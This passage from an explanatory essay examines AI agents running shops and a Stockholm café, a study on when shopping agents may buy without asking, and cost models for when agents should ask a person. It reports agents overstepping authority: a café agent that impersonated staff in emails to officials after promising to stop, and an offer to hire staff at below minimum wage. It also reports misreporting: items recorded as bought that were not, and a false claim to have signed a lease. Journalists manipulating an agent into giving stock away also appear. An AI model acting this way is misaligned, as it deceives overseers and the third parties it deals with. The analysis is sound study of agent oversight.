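One of the agents' worst plans involved almost no money. An engineer asked about a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The AI manager drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. In January, the engineer would buy the onions directly, and the two sides would settle the difference between the market price and $0.65. The shop would have been betting on the price of onions it never handled. If the price rose to $0.80, the shop would owe the engineer $60, and if it fell to $0.50, the engineer would owe the shop $60.

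Neither agent saw a problem. A colleague then told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans contracts of this kind, and the AI manager cancelled the plan.

A spending limit would have helped little here because the amounts were tiny. Checking purchases might not have helped either, since the shop wasn't buying anything and no money would change hands until January. Neither agent knew the relevant law. It was public and either could have looked it up, but neither had any reason to think onions were special. A company can guard against this without listing every odd law by allowing an agent to buy ordinary goods for stock and requiring it to ask before agreeing to any other type of contract.

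That rule would also have covered the agent's response to a report of shoplifting. The agent asked the employee who had reported the thefts to become its security officer and began negotiating pay, offering $10 an hour. Another colleague pointed out that the agent had no authority to hire anyone and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage. Both times, somebody who knew better happened to be following the conversation.

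### A newsroom shop with an $80 limit

In November 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs installed a similar shop in a newsroom. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, the agent started with $1,000 and could place orders of up to $80. Nearly 70 journalists got access to the agent and talked it into a series of bad decisions. The Wall Street Journal reported that it gave away almost all its stock and was at one point more than $1,000 in the red. The newsroom later returned one of the larger purchases, a PlayStation 5.

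A PlayStation costs several times $80, so either the limit didn't cover every order or someone allowed the purchase. Even a perfectly enforced limit would have left the agent free to set prices, and a shop loses as much by giving away $900 of snacks as by overpaying its suppliers by $900. A company that limits what an agent can buy should also limit the discounts, refunds and credits it can grant.

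After a week, Anthropic brought in a newer model and the AI manager. Both agents resisted for a while, but staff eventually persuaded them to make everything free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent's context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, had filled up with conversation, which made it easier for the agent to lose track of its original goals. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. Ordinary suppliers wouldn't spend hours trying to manipulate a buyer's software for fun, but some would do it for money.

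### A company card in San Francisco

Andon Market, a gift shop with two human employees, let its AI agent, Luna, make purchases. NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* describes Luna haggling with suppliers and paying for orders by credit card. Luna also arranged the shop's internet service, waste collection and security system. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told NBC News that the agent had "full financial autonomy" up to a cap of about $100,000. Moneywise calls that sum its budget.

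Staff still approved significant purchases, though neither outlet says what counted as significant. The agent was therefore on two steps of the commitment ladder, buying small items within a limit and waiting for approval on large ones. Luna's blog post *On Running a Real Business*, written 13 days after the opening, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that nobody approved beforehand. The post is weak evidence without the order records, because the same agent had told NBC News in an email that it signed the shop's lease, when in fact a person had signed it.

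A cap on total spending limits how much an agent can lose, but the agent can still place many bad orders before reaching it. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes one example. At a hypothetical wholesale price of $10, the shop could have bought 10,000 candles without exceeding its cap. Requiring a person to approve significant purchases wouldn't help if the agent split them into small orders. A limit on the stock of each product would be more useful for a shop of this size.

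Some of the other mistakes had little to do with price. The agent booked the internet installation for 8 a.m. on a Sunday without checking whether anyone could be there. It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, probably because it had trouble with the country menu on a website. According to Petersson, it did seem to keep track of how much money it had, whereas the agents running vending machines had kept buying when they were almost bankrupt.

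Business Today (2026) described the shop as reportedly profitable in late April. By then the shop, which had a three-year lease, had been open for less than three weeks, and visitors were coming to see the AI.

### What the café's agent lacked

Andon Labs opened its Stockholm café the same month. The agent, Mona, hired two baristas, obtained permits, opened accounts with wholesalers and bakeries, and ordered the food. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes at length from the company's blog post about the first weeks. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

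The mistakes look equally silly on the shelf, but the agent made them for different reasons:

| Mistake | What the agent probably lacked | What could have supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| 120 eggs for a café with no stove | Local knowledge | A list of kitchen equipment, or a barista |
| 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches | Practical knowledge of making sandwiches | A barista |
| 6,000 napkins | A realistic sales forecast, or memory of earlier orders | Sales and stock records |
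| Bread orders sent after the bakery's deadline | Memory | An automatic reminder |
| Ten separate supply orders in 48 hours | Memory | A list of open orders |
| A 5 a.m. delivery to a locked café | Local knowledge | The staff schedule and a list of keyholders |
| A three-year electricity contract signed without comparing prices | Access to Sweden's digital ID | A person with that ID |

The eggs show most clearly that the agent lacked local knowledge. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, the agent suggested the high-speed oven, and the baristas had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. The tomatoes are slightly different because the agent had correctly noticed that fresh ones were spoiling, but it replaced them with a product that lasts for years and doesn't belong in a fresh sandwich.

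The baristas could easily have put this knowledge into words, unlike Polanyi's cyclist, who can't explain how to balance. Any of them could have told the agent that the café had no stove. The agent was already messaging them on Slack and could have asked before it first ordered each new ingredient. It did sometimes use what they told it afterwards. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that it stopped having sandwiches made in advance after a barista said they were going bad before anyone bought them.

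The order of 6,000 napkins is harder to judge. If 50 customers a day use two napkins each, the order will last 60 days, which is a reasonable supply for a café with enough storage. With ten customers a day, it will last 300 days. The order looks absurd partly because so few people came, and a human manager opening a new café might also have been too optimistic.

### Orders the agent forgot

Other errors came from the agent's limited memory. In *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026), Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs says the agent completely forgets past orders once they leave its context window. It sometimes bought far too much bread. On other days it missed the bakeries' deadlines, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Business Today reports that the agent worked in cycles of roughly 30 minutes. It therefore had plenty of chances each day to order in time, but it needed a timely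 reminder of the deadline.

Companies can fix this without a better model. Ordinary software can keep the list of open orders and show it to the agent before each new one, much as the office shop displayed what it had paid for its stock. The agent's own notes aren't a safe substitute. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial in which about 25 journalists at Fortune asked an Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for a conference. The agent lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the event. The supplies arrived just in time. A list built from suppliers' confirmations would have shown much earlier that the items hadn't been bought.

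### Contracts the agent could sign without asking

More memory wouldn't have removed the obstacle that led to the electricity contract. Many Swedish companies and public services identify people through BankID, which the agent couldn't use. The Croatian news site tportal reports that the agent signed a three-year contract with the energy company Vattenfall, without comparing prices, because Vattenfall didn't ask for BankID. It chose an internet provider similarly. No comparison of electricity prices has appeared, so the price may have been good.

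The agent did ask people for help with business registration and tax filings, where it couldn't continue without BankID. With electricity, it could work around the obstacle, so it kept going. An agent that asks for help only when it is stuck will miss these cases, because it can still finish the task, but on worse terms. An agent should also have to ask when a technical problem rules out most of the suppliers it would otherwise compare. Here, a person with BankID could have fetched the missing quotes.

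The length of the contract was another reason to stop. If the bill came to 2,000 kronor a month, a limit applied only to the first payment would count the contract as a 2,000-kronor purchase, even though the café had committed to paying 72,000. Spending limits for agents need to include everything the business will owe before it can leave the contract.

The same lack of standing led to a more serious problem when the agent applied for an alcohol licence. It emailed officials under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would take a real person more seriously. After a warning, it promised to stop, then did it again under another colleague's name. Telling it to stop was evidently not enough, and the company needed to prevent the agent's email account from sending messages in anyone else's name.

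Some of these mistakes also affected suppliers. When the agent got an order wrong, it often sent them several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change it. Willison objects on ethical grounds that the experiment wastes the time of people who never agreed to take part, and argues that a person should review outgoing actions that affect others. A café also has a commercial reason to review them. A new customer lacks the goodwill that let the buyers in Macaulay's study cancel freely, and suppliers may soon lose patience with frequent emergency emails.

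Reviewing every email would take away much of the agent's freedom, which Andon Labs set out to test. If people had reviewed only first orders, unusual quantities and contracts lasting more than a month, they would have caught the eggs, the tomatoes and the electricity, and the agent could still have handled the daily bread orders itself.

### Empty shelves by November

By 11 May, the café had taken in more than $5,700 in sales, but less than $5,000 remained of a budget that Brooks puts at just over $21,000. Much of the money had gone to one-time setup costs. In June, a screen in the café showed 18,486 kronor left from a starting budget of 300,000, or about $28,000 by Nextgov/FCW's conversion. Andon Labs may have added money between the two reports.

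The agent's habits had also changed after Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 to compare how the two ran the business. With Gemini, the agent had filled a shelf with unwanted goods. A barista said it now checked stock down to the box. But on the day of the June visit, it had ordered no cinnamon buns, and most of the menu was unavailable.

The latest results are no better. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café records fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the AI model's running costs match or exceed the revenue. Even a free model wouldn't make the café profitable at that level, because ten purchases at an assumed 60 kronor bring in 600 kronor, far less than a day's pay for one barista in Stockholm.

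Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese article that seems to retell the same visit, gives a possible reason. Over the summer, the agent had noticed that unsold pastries were being thrown away, so it stopped buying fresh food, leaving only a wrapped chocolate ball. A barista said that office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left. By then Andon Labs had moved the agent to a newer OpenAI model, but the café still had no pastries.

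Some waste is normal in a profitable café. Suppose a bun costs 12 kronor and sells for 40. If the café buys ten and sells six, it takes in 240 kronor, spends 120 and keeps 120, even though it throws four buns away. One more bun is worth buying whenever the chance of selling it is above 12 ÷ 40, or 30%. Buying none avoids the waste but loses the profit, as well as the sale of any coffee customers would have bought with the buns.

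The agent could count unsold buns, but when a shop orders too little, the lost sales leave no record. Only the baristas saw people leave without buying. The agent could have asked them each evening how many people had wanted something the café didn't have, which would have given it the other number it needed to decide how much to order.

### What a fair comparison would need

None of these experiments included a matching business run by a person. New cafés often lose money, and this one might have struggled even under an experienced manager with the same location and budget. Mistakes are also overrepresented in the published record. Andon Labs chose these businesses to find out where agents fail, Anthropic's staff and the journalists were trying to trick theirs, and the café's "shelf of shame" held only bad orders. Without the total number of orders, we can't tell from the eggs and tomatoes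 how often the agent bought badly. The barista who started the shelf told Dagens PS, in *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*, that ordering wasn't the agent's strong point but that it was surprisingly good as a boss.

Lukas Petersson is much more positive about vending machines, the simplest business. He told Lichtenberg that after a year of running them, he didn't think humans could do much better. He also said that agents do worse as a business gets more complicated, and that shops and cafés are messier. That fits the results from San Francisco and Stockholm, but he runs the company behind the experiments, and he gave no figures from a vending business run by people.

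Petersson suggests that large companies let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one to see where the AI fails. For purchasing, the agent could draft every order while a manager placed the real ones, and the company could compare the two after a few months without paying for any of the agent's bad orders. The comparison would quickly reveal a mistake like ordering 120 eggs. It would be less likely to reveal that a delivery would arrive at a locked door at 5 a.m., because the agent's orders would never be sent to a supplier.

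## An experiment on when an agent may buy without asking

The café's agent asked for help when it got stuck and otherwise bought whatever it had decided on. People don't want to be asked about every small purchase, so a company needs a way to tell which ones the agent should ask about. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) compared the purchases of 16 AI models with people's judgments of the same cases. The three researchers work at the research arm of ZOZO, a Japanese online fashion retailer.

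### Whether a product fits and whether the agent may buy it

Most tests of shopping agents check whether the agent picks a product the user would like. Shimizu and colleagues treat permission to buy it as a separate question. A shopper who hates narrow shoes may agree that a wide-toed sneaker suits them and still want to see the return policy before paying. The permission question has three possible answers: don't buy, confirm first, or buy automatically.

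Besides fit, the experiment varied four things that might affect the answer. Evidence sufficiency is whether the available information settles the buyer's concern about a product or vendor. For example, "runs true to size" doesn't settle whether a shoe is wide enough at the toe. Reversibility is whether the buyer can undo a wrong purchase. The other two are urgency and the price relative to the most the shopper would let an agent spend.

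The experiment assumed that the agent already had the technical means and authority to pay. In a company, the delegation of authority sets the agent's spending limits, but the agent still has to judge purchases within them.

### One change at a time

The researchers searched Amazon clothing reviews for shoppers who had raised the same concern, such as poor fit, about at least two purchases. For hotels, they took concerns such as noise from Booking.com reviews. They then wrote a favourable case for each shopper or guest, in which the product suits their taste, the information settles the concern, they can return the product or cancel the booking, the price is normal and there is no rush.

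They then usually changed one factor and kept the product and the request the same. If a model buys a hoodie when the shop accepts returns but stops when the sale is final, the return policy explains the difference. A few cases combined two problems, such as a low-stock notice on a product with no useful information.

Fifteen people played the part of the shopper and chose the most they would let the agent do without checking back. One of them judged all 270 cases and the others judged 60 each, for a total of 1,110 judgments. The models, which included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received standing instructions at five levels, from an instruction to ask if they had any doubt to an instruction to buy the best match and not bother checking.

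### What people allowed

Even when every factor was favourable, the judges withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 judgments. They refused the purchase in only four of those and asked the agent to confirm first in the other 33. Two of the 15 judges are authors of the paper, though one joined later and both answered before seeing any results. The other 13 judges withheld permission in 25 of 45 judgments, so the authors' answers don't explain the result.

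Surveys find even less willingness. Wright, Oteh and colleagues (2026), in *Talk to my AI agent*, report on 25,590 consumers in 16 countries whom the consultancy Accenture surveyed. Of these, 74% would let an agent carry out specific tasks, 32% would let it choose a product for them to approve, and 9% would let it buy on its own within limits. Other surveys of Americans put unreviewed buying in the same range:

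- 9% of AI-using shoppers, for holiday gifts within a budget, according to The Paypers' *Zeta survey on AI holiday shopping*
- at most 11% for any product category, according to Gartner (2026)
- 13% of holiday shoppers, according to Search Engine Journal's *Shoppers Let AI Shop But Want The Final Say, Data Shows*, which adds that the sponsor, Samsung Ads, didn't explain how it recruited respondents

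By comparison, the judges allowed automatic purchase in 41% of their judgments on the favourable cases. Both the samples and the questions differ. People answering a general survey question have to imagine bad purchases as well as good ones, while the judges were assessing a particular product and all the facts they had about it were satisfactory.

Wording also matters within a single survey. In Accenture's *Holiday shopping 2026* (2026), US shoppers would let an agent spend an average of $102 on gifts without their approval. Yet ConsumerAffairs' *Nearly 3 in 10 shoppers trust AI more than themselves* reports that only 8% in the same survey would let an agent buy independently. If only that 8% had named a sum above zero, they would have had to average $1,275 to produce the overall $102, and the average planned holiday spend was just $737. Apparently, many people who reject independent buying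 in general accept it up to a dollar limit.

Types of purchase also rank differently in the survey and the experiment. Travel came last for autonomous buying in the survey by Wright and colleagues, at 7.0%, but the judges in the experiment allowed automatic purchase twice as often for hotels (50%) as for clothing (25%). A company that wants to know what its staff would let an agent buy should therefore show them actual orders.

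Shoppers have some reason to be cautious about AI shopping agents. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a trial in which Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase or suggestion that suited the shopper.

### What the models did

The table shows how often the models held back from buying, averaged over all 16.

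| Case | Most cautious instruction | Most permissive instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing, nothing wrong | 66% | 3% |
| Clothing, weak evidence | 100% | 60% |
| Clothing, no evidence and low stock | 100% | 58% |
| Clothing, final sale | 92% | 17% |
| Hotel, weak evidence | 98% | 59% |
| Hotel, non-refundable | 81% | 10% |

The models were much less cautious about non-returnable items when the instructions were permissive. Part of this change was general, since they also stopped hesitating over clothes with nothing wrong. But under the permissive instruction, weak evidence still raised the rate of holding back from 3% to 60%, while a final sale raised it only to 17%. The human judges agreed more about final sales than about any other factor, and nearly all of them wanted the agent to confirm before buying.

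The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Under permissive instructions, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and most of the Gemini models still held back from buying nearly every time the evidence was weak, while the small GPT models almost never held back.

Price affected purchases mainly at the stated ceiling. When a product cost 20% more than the ceiling, the models bought it 0.4% of the time. Below the ceiling, under the three more permissive instructions, they bought 91% to 99% of the time, whether the product cost 12% of the ceiling or 90%. Buying near the ceiling isn't clearly a mistake, since someone who sets a ceiling of $100 has arguably agreed to pay $90, and the judges disagreed among themselves about price more than about most other factors.

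In 60% of purchases on weak evidence, the model had read the product page correctly and marked the evidence as missing or conflicting, but bought anyway. The models also bought 89% of items that the case described as a poor match for the shopper's taste, although 71% of human judgments were against automatic purchase. The models almost never chose to ask. When a suspiciously cheap product came from an unrated seller, they either bought it or declined, although more than a third of the judges' answers were to confirm first.

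### Putting numbers on overreach and overcaution

The opposite of overreach is overcaution, when an agent asks or refuses where the person would have let it buy. To measure both, count "don't buy" as 0, "confirm first" as 1 and "buy automatically" as 2. If a is the agent's action and h is the person's limit, then:

- Overreach = the average of max(0, a − h)
- Overcaution = the average of max(0, h − a)

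Suppose four people answer 0, 1, 1 and 2. An agent that always buys scores (2 + 1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 1.0 for overreach and 0 for overcaution. An agent that always asks scores 0.25 on both.

Under the most permissive instruction, GPT-5 mini, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen3-Next-80B and Llama 4 Scout scored above 0.85 for overreach and at most 0.12 for overcaution. The models that overreached least had the highest overcaution scores, up to 0.61.

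These scores give an unnecessary question the same weight as a purchase the person wanted to check first, but the purchase is worse if the item is a $30,000 machine, and the question may be worse if it is a box of pens. The judges also gave one answer per case, whichever instruction the model later received, so a model told not to bother the shopper could be scored as overreaching for obeying. Still, a shopper who gives that instruction probably doesn't mean it to cover a final-sale item with no information about the one feature they care about.

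### A second model that checks the evidence

Shimizu and colleagues tested a safeguard against purchases based on weak evidence. Whenever a model proposed to buy, a separate, cheaper model checked whether the product information settled the shopper's concern. If it didn't, the proposed purchase became a request for confirmation.

The check removed every weak-evidence purchase by all 16 models. Under the most permissive instruction, it produced 181 confirmation requests, compared with 657 if the agents had asked before every purchase. The shopping model's own assessment of the evidence would have caught only 60% of the weak-evidence purchases.

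The checker was of about the same class as GPT-5 mini, which was among the models that overreached most when doing the shopping. The likely explanation is that the checker had a much narrower job, with no purchase to complete and no instruction to leave the shopper alone. Anthropic's AI shop manager, by contrast, ran on the same model as the agent it supervised and had to weigh the same customers' pleas.

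The checker agreed with the researchers' labels in 96% of cases, but this overstates how well it would do on real product pages. The researchers wrote each product description to settle the concern, contradict it or leave it out, and labeled it accordingly, so the checker only had to spot deliberate gaps. On a real page, the evidence might be a single review by a customer whose feet are shaped differently from the buyer's. And if a vendor's data sheet is false, a checker that reads only the data sheet will accept it.

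The 181 requests are also fewer than people would have wanted. The check let the other 476 purchases through because their evidence was adequate, but most judgments were against buying automatically, even in the favourable cases. The check also doesn't address final sales or unrated sellers. A company could handle those with ordinary software, since a program can look up whether a purchase is marked "no returns" or a seller is marked "new vendor".

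### Learning one person's line

The judges disagreed a lot, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Careless answers would be unpredictable, so the researchers tested whether each person's judgments followed a pattern. They fitted a simple statistical model to some of a person's answers and used it to predict whether that person would allow automatic purchase in the remaining cases.

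With 30 to 40 judgments to learn from, the predictions had a median score of 0.79, or about four in five correct, and scores for individuals ranged from 0.61 to 0.93. Always guessing a person's more common answer is right about 68% of the time, so the median is less impressive than it sounds. The best of the 80 combinations of shopping model and instruction reached 72%. Most of the judges gave only 60 answers, which left few for testing. Nobody judged the same case twice, so the study can't show whether a person's standard stays the same from week to week.

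The line did not transfer between domains. A model trained on one person's clothing judgments and applied to hotels, or the other way round, scored 0.31 to 0.32, about the same as random guessing among the three possible answers. Within a domain it scored 0.83 to 0.91. This test used only the one judge who had answered every case, so it is weak evidence about people in general. It is still a good reason not to infer what a buyer would allow for machine parts from their habits with office supplies.

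The researchers also turned each person's pattern into a short list of rules and gave it to the shopping models. All 16 then made fewer unauthorised purchases. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 42% to 11%, but Qwen3-Next-80B's fell only from 87% to 48%. However, the models also failed to make 36% of the purchases people would have allowed, up from 15%. The rules came from the same cases the models then faced, so the test measures how well models follow the rules, not whether the rules are good.

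### A business order, factor by factor

Suppose the pump-seal factory needs special seals for a pump that carries a hot caustic solution. Its agent may spend up to $10,000 and finds a set for $3,200.

| Factor | What the agent finds | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | Right dimensions, and a brand the plant likes | The seals are a good candidate |
| Evidence | The data sheet gives a temperature limit but doesn't mention caustics | The main concern is still open |
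| Reversibility | The vendor makes the seals to order and takes no returns | A mistake costs the whole price |
| Price | $3,200, against $3,100 last year | No reason to stop |
| Urgency | The vendor says the offer ends today, but the plant has a spare set | No reason to hurry |

The agent should ask, although the seals fit, the price is normal and the order is far below the limit. A rough calculation shows why. Say that asking takes $10 of the supervisor's time and that returning unsuitable seals, where the vendor allows it, costs $150. A data sheet that covers caustics leaves a 1% chance that the seals are wrong, and one that doesn't leaves a 20% chance. The expected loss from buying without asking is then:

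| | Vendor accepts returns | Final sale |
|---|---|---|
| Data sheet covers caustics | $1.50 | $32 |
| Data sheet doesn't mention them | $30 | $640 |

Only the top left figure is below the $10 cost of asking. Weak evidence or a final sale is enough on its own to justify a question. Together they make the case for asking much stronger because their effects multiply.

Urgency can change whether the agent should ask. If the pump were standing idle at a cost of $6,000 a day and the supervisor took an hour to reply, asking would cost about $260. The agent should then buy the final-sale seals with the complete data sheet, but it should still ask about the seals whose data sheet leaves out caustics.

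A return policy also refunds only the seals, not the production the plant loses if a wrong one fails inside the pump. If a failure costs $6,000, even a 1% chance of one adds $60 to the expected loss, so the agent should ask in all four cases unless somebody checks the seals before fitting them.

### From shoppers to company buyers

The judges imagined spending their own money on clothes and hotel rooms, whereas a company buyer spends an employer's money under written rules and may have to explain the purchase later. That could make a buyer more or less careful than a shopper. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, pooled 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between the risks people take for themselves and for others, though the kind of decision and its framing mattered. So there is no general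 correction for the judges' answers. Choosing for another person is also only a rough proxy for buying under a spending policy.

Written rules should remove some of the disagreement. The judges differed widely over price, and a delegation of authority settles much of that by setting a spending limit. Mastercard's *Encoding trust* argues that business purchasing suits agents better than consumer shopping does because it is more structured and already follows policies. Mastercard would profit from payments by agents, but the argument is sound, though it applies less to evidence. Even a policy that specifies who may approve $3,200 rarely specifies how much a data sheet has to prove. Buyers seem unconvinced. In BCG's survey of more than 200 technology and purchasing staff, 71% named trust in autonomous decisions as an obstacle to using agents.

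In a company, it is also less clear whose preferences an agent should learn from when deciding whether to ask before it buys. Unlike a shopper spending their own money, a buyer who accepts a final sale risks the company's. I think the agent should learn a buyer's habits only within limits the company sets for everyone, such as always confirming orders it can't return.

An agent trained on a company's thousands of past approvals would learn to do what tired approvers let through. The people in Yan's experiment, for example, approved many overreaching actions when asked. The judges in this experiment, by contrast, had no task to finish and could think about each case. A company could copy those conditions by asking its buyers to sort 40 old orders from one category into the three answers, without showing them what happened at the time. Giving several buyers the same orders, and repeating some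 a month later, would also show whether they agree with each other and with their own earlier answers.

### What a spending limit misses

A stated spending ceiling was the only boundary that nearly every model respected. Enforcing the limit in software is still worthwhile, because if 0.4% of orders exceed the ceiling, a company that places many orders will see some that do. But enforcement mainly protects the company where the models already behave well. It would not have stopped any of the purchases on weak evidence, the final sales or the suspicious bargains, because they all cost less than the ceiling.

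Newer models show the same gap. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, small budgets to buy data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The models passed 94% of the tasks that tested budgeting but only 66% of those that tested resistance to sellers' tricks. When a seller asked them to pay again for data they had already bought, they paid in 52 of 108 cases. Overspending was not the main cause of any of the 175 failed runs.

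The models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every budgeting task but only seven of the 26 tasks with dishonest sellers, while GPT-6 Astra passed all 26. The payments were tiny, often a tenth of a cent, and the researchers' company runs the gateway they used to test the models. The results still show that good budgeting does not predict whether an agent will pay the same bill twice.

An agent's total spending reveals little about whether it bought correctly. In one pair of runs, Sonnet paid a seller $0.001 a second time for the same file and finished at $0.013. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to pay again, bought the file elsewhere for $0.010 and finished at $0.022. Both stayed within the $0.024 budget, and Sonnet, which failed, spent less. Chen and colleagues recommend checking each charge against earlier receipts and the seller's list price, which ordinary software can do.

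Companies can also write rules based on factors other than the amount, such as whether an order can be reversed. In an example from *Think Before You Act* (2026), an agent sends a $45,000 order to a manager because it exceeds a $10,000 threshold and nobody can reverse it. With only the threshold, the agent could buy a $9,000 made-to-order part without asking, even if nobody could reverse the order.

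Even the spending limit can be out of date if the agent checks it too early. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical buyer who mistakenly lets an agent spend up to $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. The program that enforces the limit has to read the current figure when the order goes out.

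## Procurement agents that must search, ask or carry on working

A spending limit lets through many orders that a person would have wanted to see, so an agent needs a better way to choose its questions. It can compare what a question is likely to save with how much of someone's time the answer will take. The comparison gets harder when one manager runs several agents, because answering one keeps the others waiting.

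### What one question is worth

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied this reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could do nothing, ask, or act by opening the calendar and filling in an appointment. Each option has one value if the user wants help and another if not, and the best option is the one with the highest average value, weighted by the probability of each case. Suppose, using invented values, that acting is worth 1 if the user wants help and 0 if not, asking is worth 0.9 and 0.7 respectively, and doing nothing is worth 0.3 and 1. The program should then do nothing when the chance that the user wants help is below 33%, ask when it is between 33% and 87.5%, and act when it is higher. An unwanted calendar does more harm when the user is concentrating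 on something else, so the program should be more certain before acting in that case.

For an agent with an order ready to send, a simplified version of the rule is to ask when p × L × h > c:

- p is the chance that the order is wrong
- L is the loss the company could not recover
- h is the chance that the person would catch the error
- c is the cost of asking, including any delay

The figures below are invented, with p = 0.05 and h = 0.6 throughout.

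| Order | Price | L | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-to-order machine part | $3,000 | $3,000 | $90 |
| Returnable toner cartridge | $60 | $10 | $0.30 |
| Returnable laptops | $9,000 | $150 | $4.50 |
| Gasket that would stop production if it failed | $40 | $6,000 | $180 |

If asking costs $5, the agent should ask about the machine part and the gasket. Under a rule that sends every order above $1,000 to a manager, it would ask about the machine part and the laptops instead. Price is a poor estimate of the loss, L, because a refund can make L much smaller than the price, and a production stoppage can make it much larger.

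The earlier calculation for the caustic-solution seals assumed that the supervisor would catch every mistake. For the final-sale seals with a complete data sheet, the expected loss was $32 and asking cost $10. If the supervisor would catch only 30% of bad orders, asking is worth $9.60, which is less than it costs, so the agent should order without asking. Yan found an h of about 0.6 when people had to approve every action.

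A person can often supply a fact the agent is missing, as well as stop a bad order. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for deciding when to ask. The agent estimates how likely each possible answer is, works out what it would do after each one, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the factory needs its seals this week. A fast vendor charges $400 more than a slow one, and late seals would cost $3,000. If the agent doesn't ask, it should pay the extra $400, because the expected loss from using the slow vendor is $900. If it asks, it pays the $400 only 30% of the time, or $120 on average, so asking is worth $280. In tests that included choosing flights and shopping from vague requests, this method of valuing questions matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

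Both calculations depend on a probability that the agent has to estimate from what it can see, so it is most likely to skip a question when the supervisor has tacit knowledge that it lacks. Suppose the records show no problems with a vendor, and the agent puts the chance of a bad $3,000 order at 1%. Asking then seems to be worth $18, and if it costs $20, the agent sends the order without asking. But the supervisor remembers that the last batch swelled in hot water and would put the chance at 20%, which makes the question worth $360.

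A company can get a better starting estimate of how likely its buyers are to reject an order by checking how often they rejected similar ones. That average won't identify a vendor with a bad batch. If the agent also asks buyers about a small random share of the orders it considers safe, the company can at least learn how often the agent is wrong about them.

### One manager, several agents

The burden of answering an agent's question also depends on how many other questions the person has to answer. In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, Danjou, a chief executive who runs between five and 20 agents on a busy day, describes himself as the slowest part of his company. When he runs too many, he forgets what an agent was working on and approves sales emails he hasn't really read. Clark (2026), in *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?*, quotes an adviser on the future of work who has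 learned to run no more than two or three agents at once.

Survey evidence also suggests that a company shouldn't treat c as the same for the first question of the day and the fortieth. Alberto, in *How to Stop AI Agents From Frying Your Brain*, reports on a BCG study of 1,488 full-time US workers, in which the amount of oversight the AI required was the strongest predictor of mental fatigue. People using up to three agents reported productivity gains, while those using four or more felt less productive. The survey can't show that the agents caused the fatigue, since people with too much work may also start more agents.

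*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when an agent should search, ask or carry on working. Its running example is a procurement manager whose agents each handle a different purchase. Each agent is unaware of one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time, which may or may not be recorded in earlier orders.

In each short period, an agent can search the records once or do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing answer, such as calculating suppliers' delivered prices. It can also send the manager a question and carry on while it waits. The manager is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each. If a search finds the answer first, the agent withdraws its question. The aim is to minimise the total cost of delays, searches, interruptions and answers across all the purchases.

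### When to stop searching

In this model, p is the chance that the answer is on record at all, and α is the chance that one search finds it if it is. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

q(k) = pα(1−α)^k / (1−p+p(1−α)^k)

The denominator is the chance that the first k searches all fail, either because the answer isn't on record or because the agent missed it each time. The numerator is the chance that those k searches fail and the next one succeeds. Each failed search makes it more likely that the answer isn't on record.

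The table uses p = 0.8 and α = 0.5. For the last column, we assume each period of delay costs $4, an answer takes $2 of the manager's time, and the manager is available half the time, so the average wait is two periods. A successful search then saves $10.

| Failed searches so far | Chance the answer is on record | Chance the next search finds it | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% | $4.00 |
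| 1 | 67% | 33% | $3.33 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | $2.50 |
| 3 | 33% | 17% | $1.67 |

If a search costs $3, an agent that has asked its question and has nothing else to do should search twice while the manager is away, then wait. An agent that hasn't asked yet may have reason to search longer, because a successful search would also spare the manager an interruption. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the agent should ask immediately if an interruption is no worse than one and a half periods of delay, but should ask only after three failed searches if it is as bad as eight periods.

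### Why a busy agent may ask sooner

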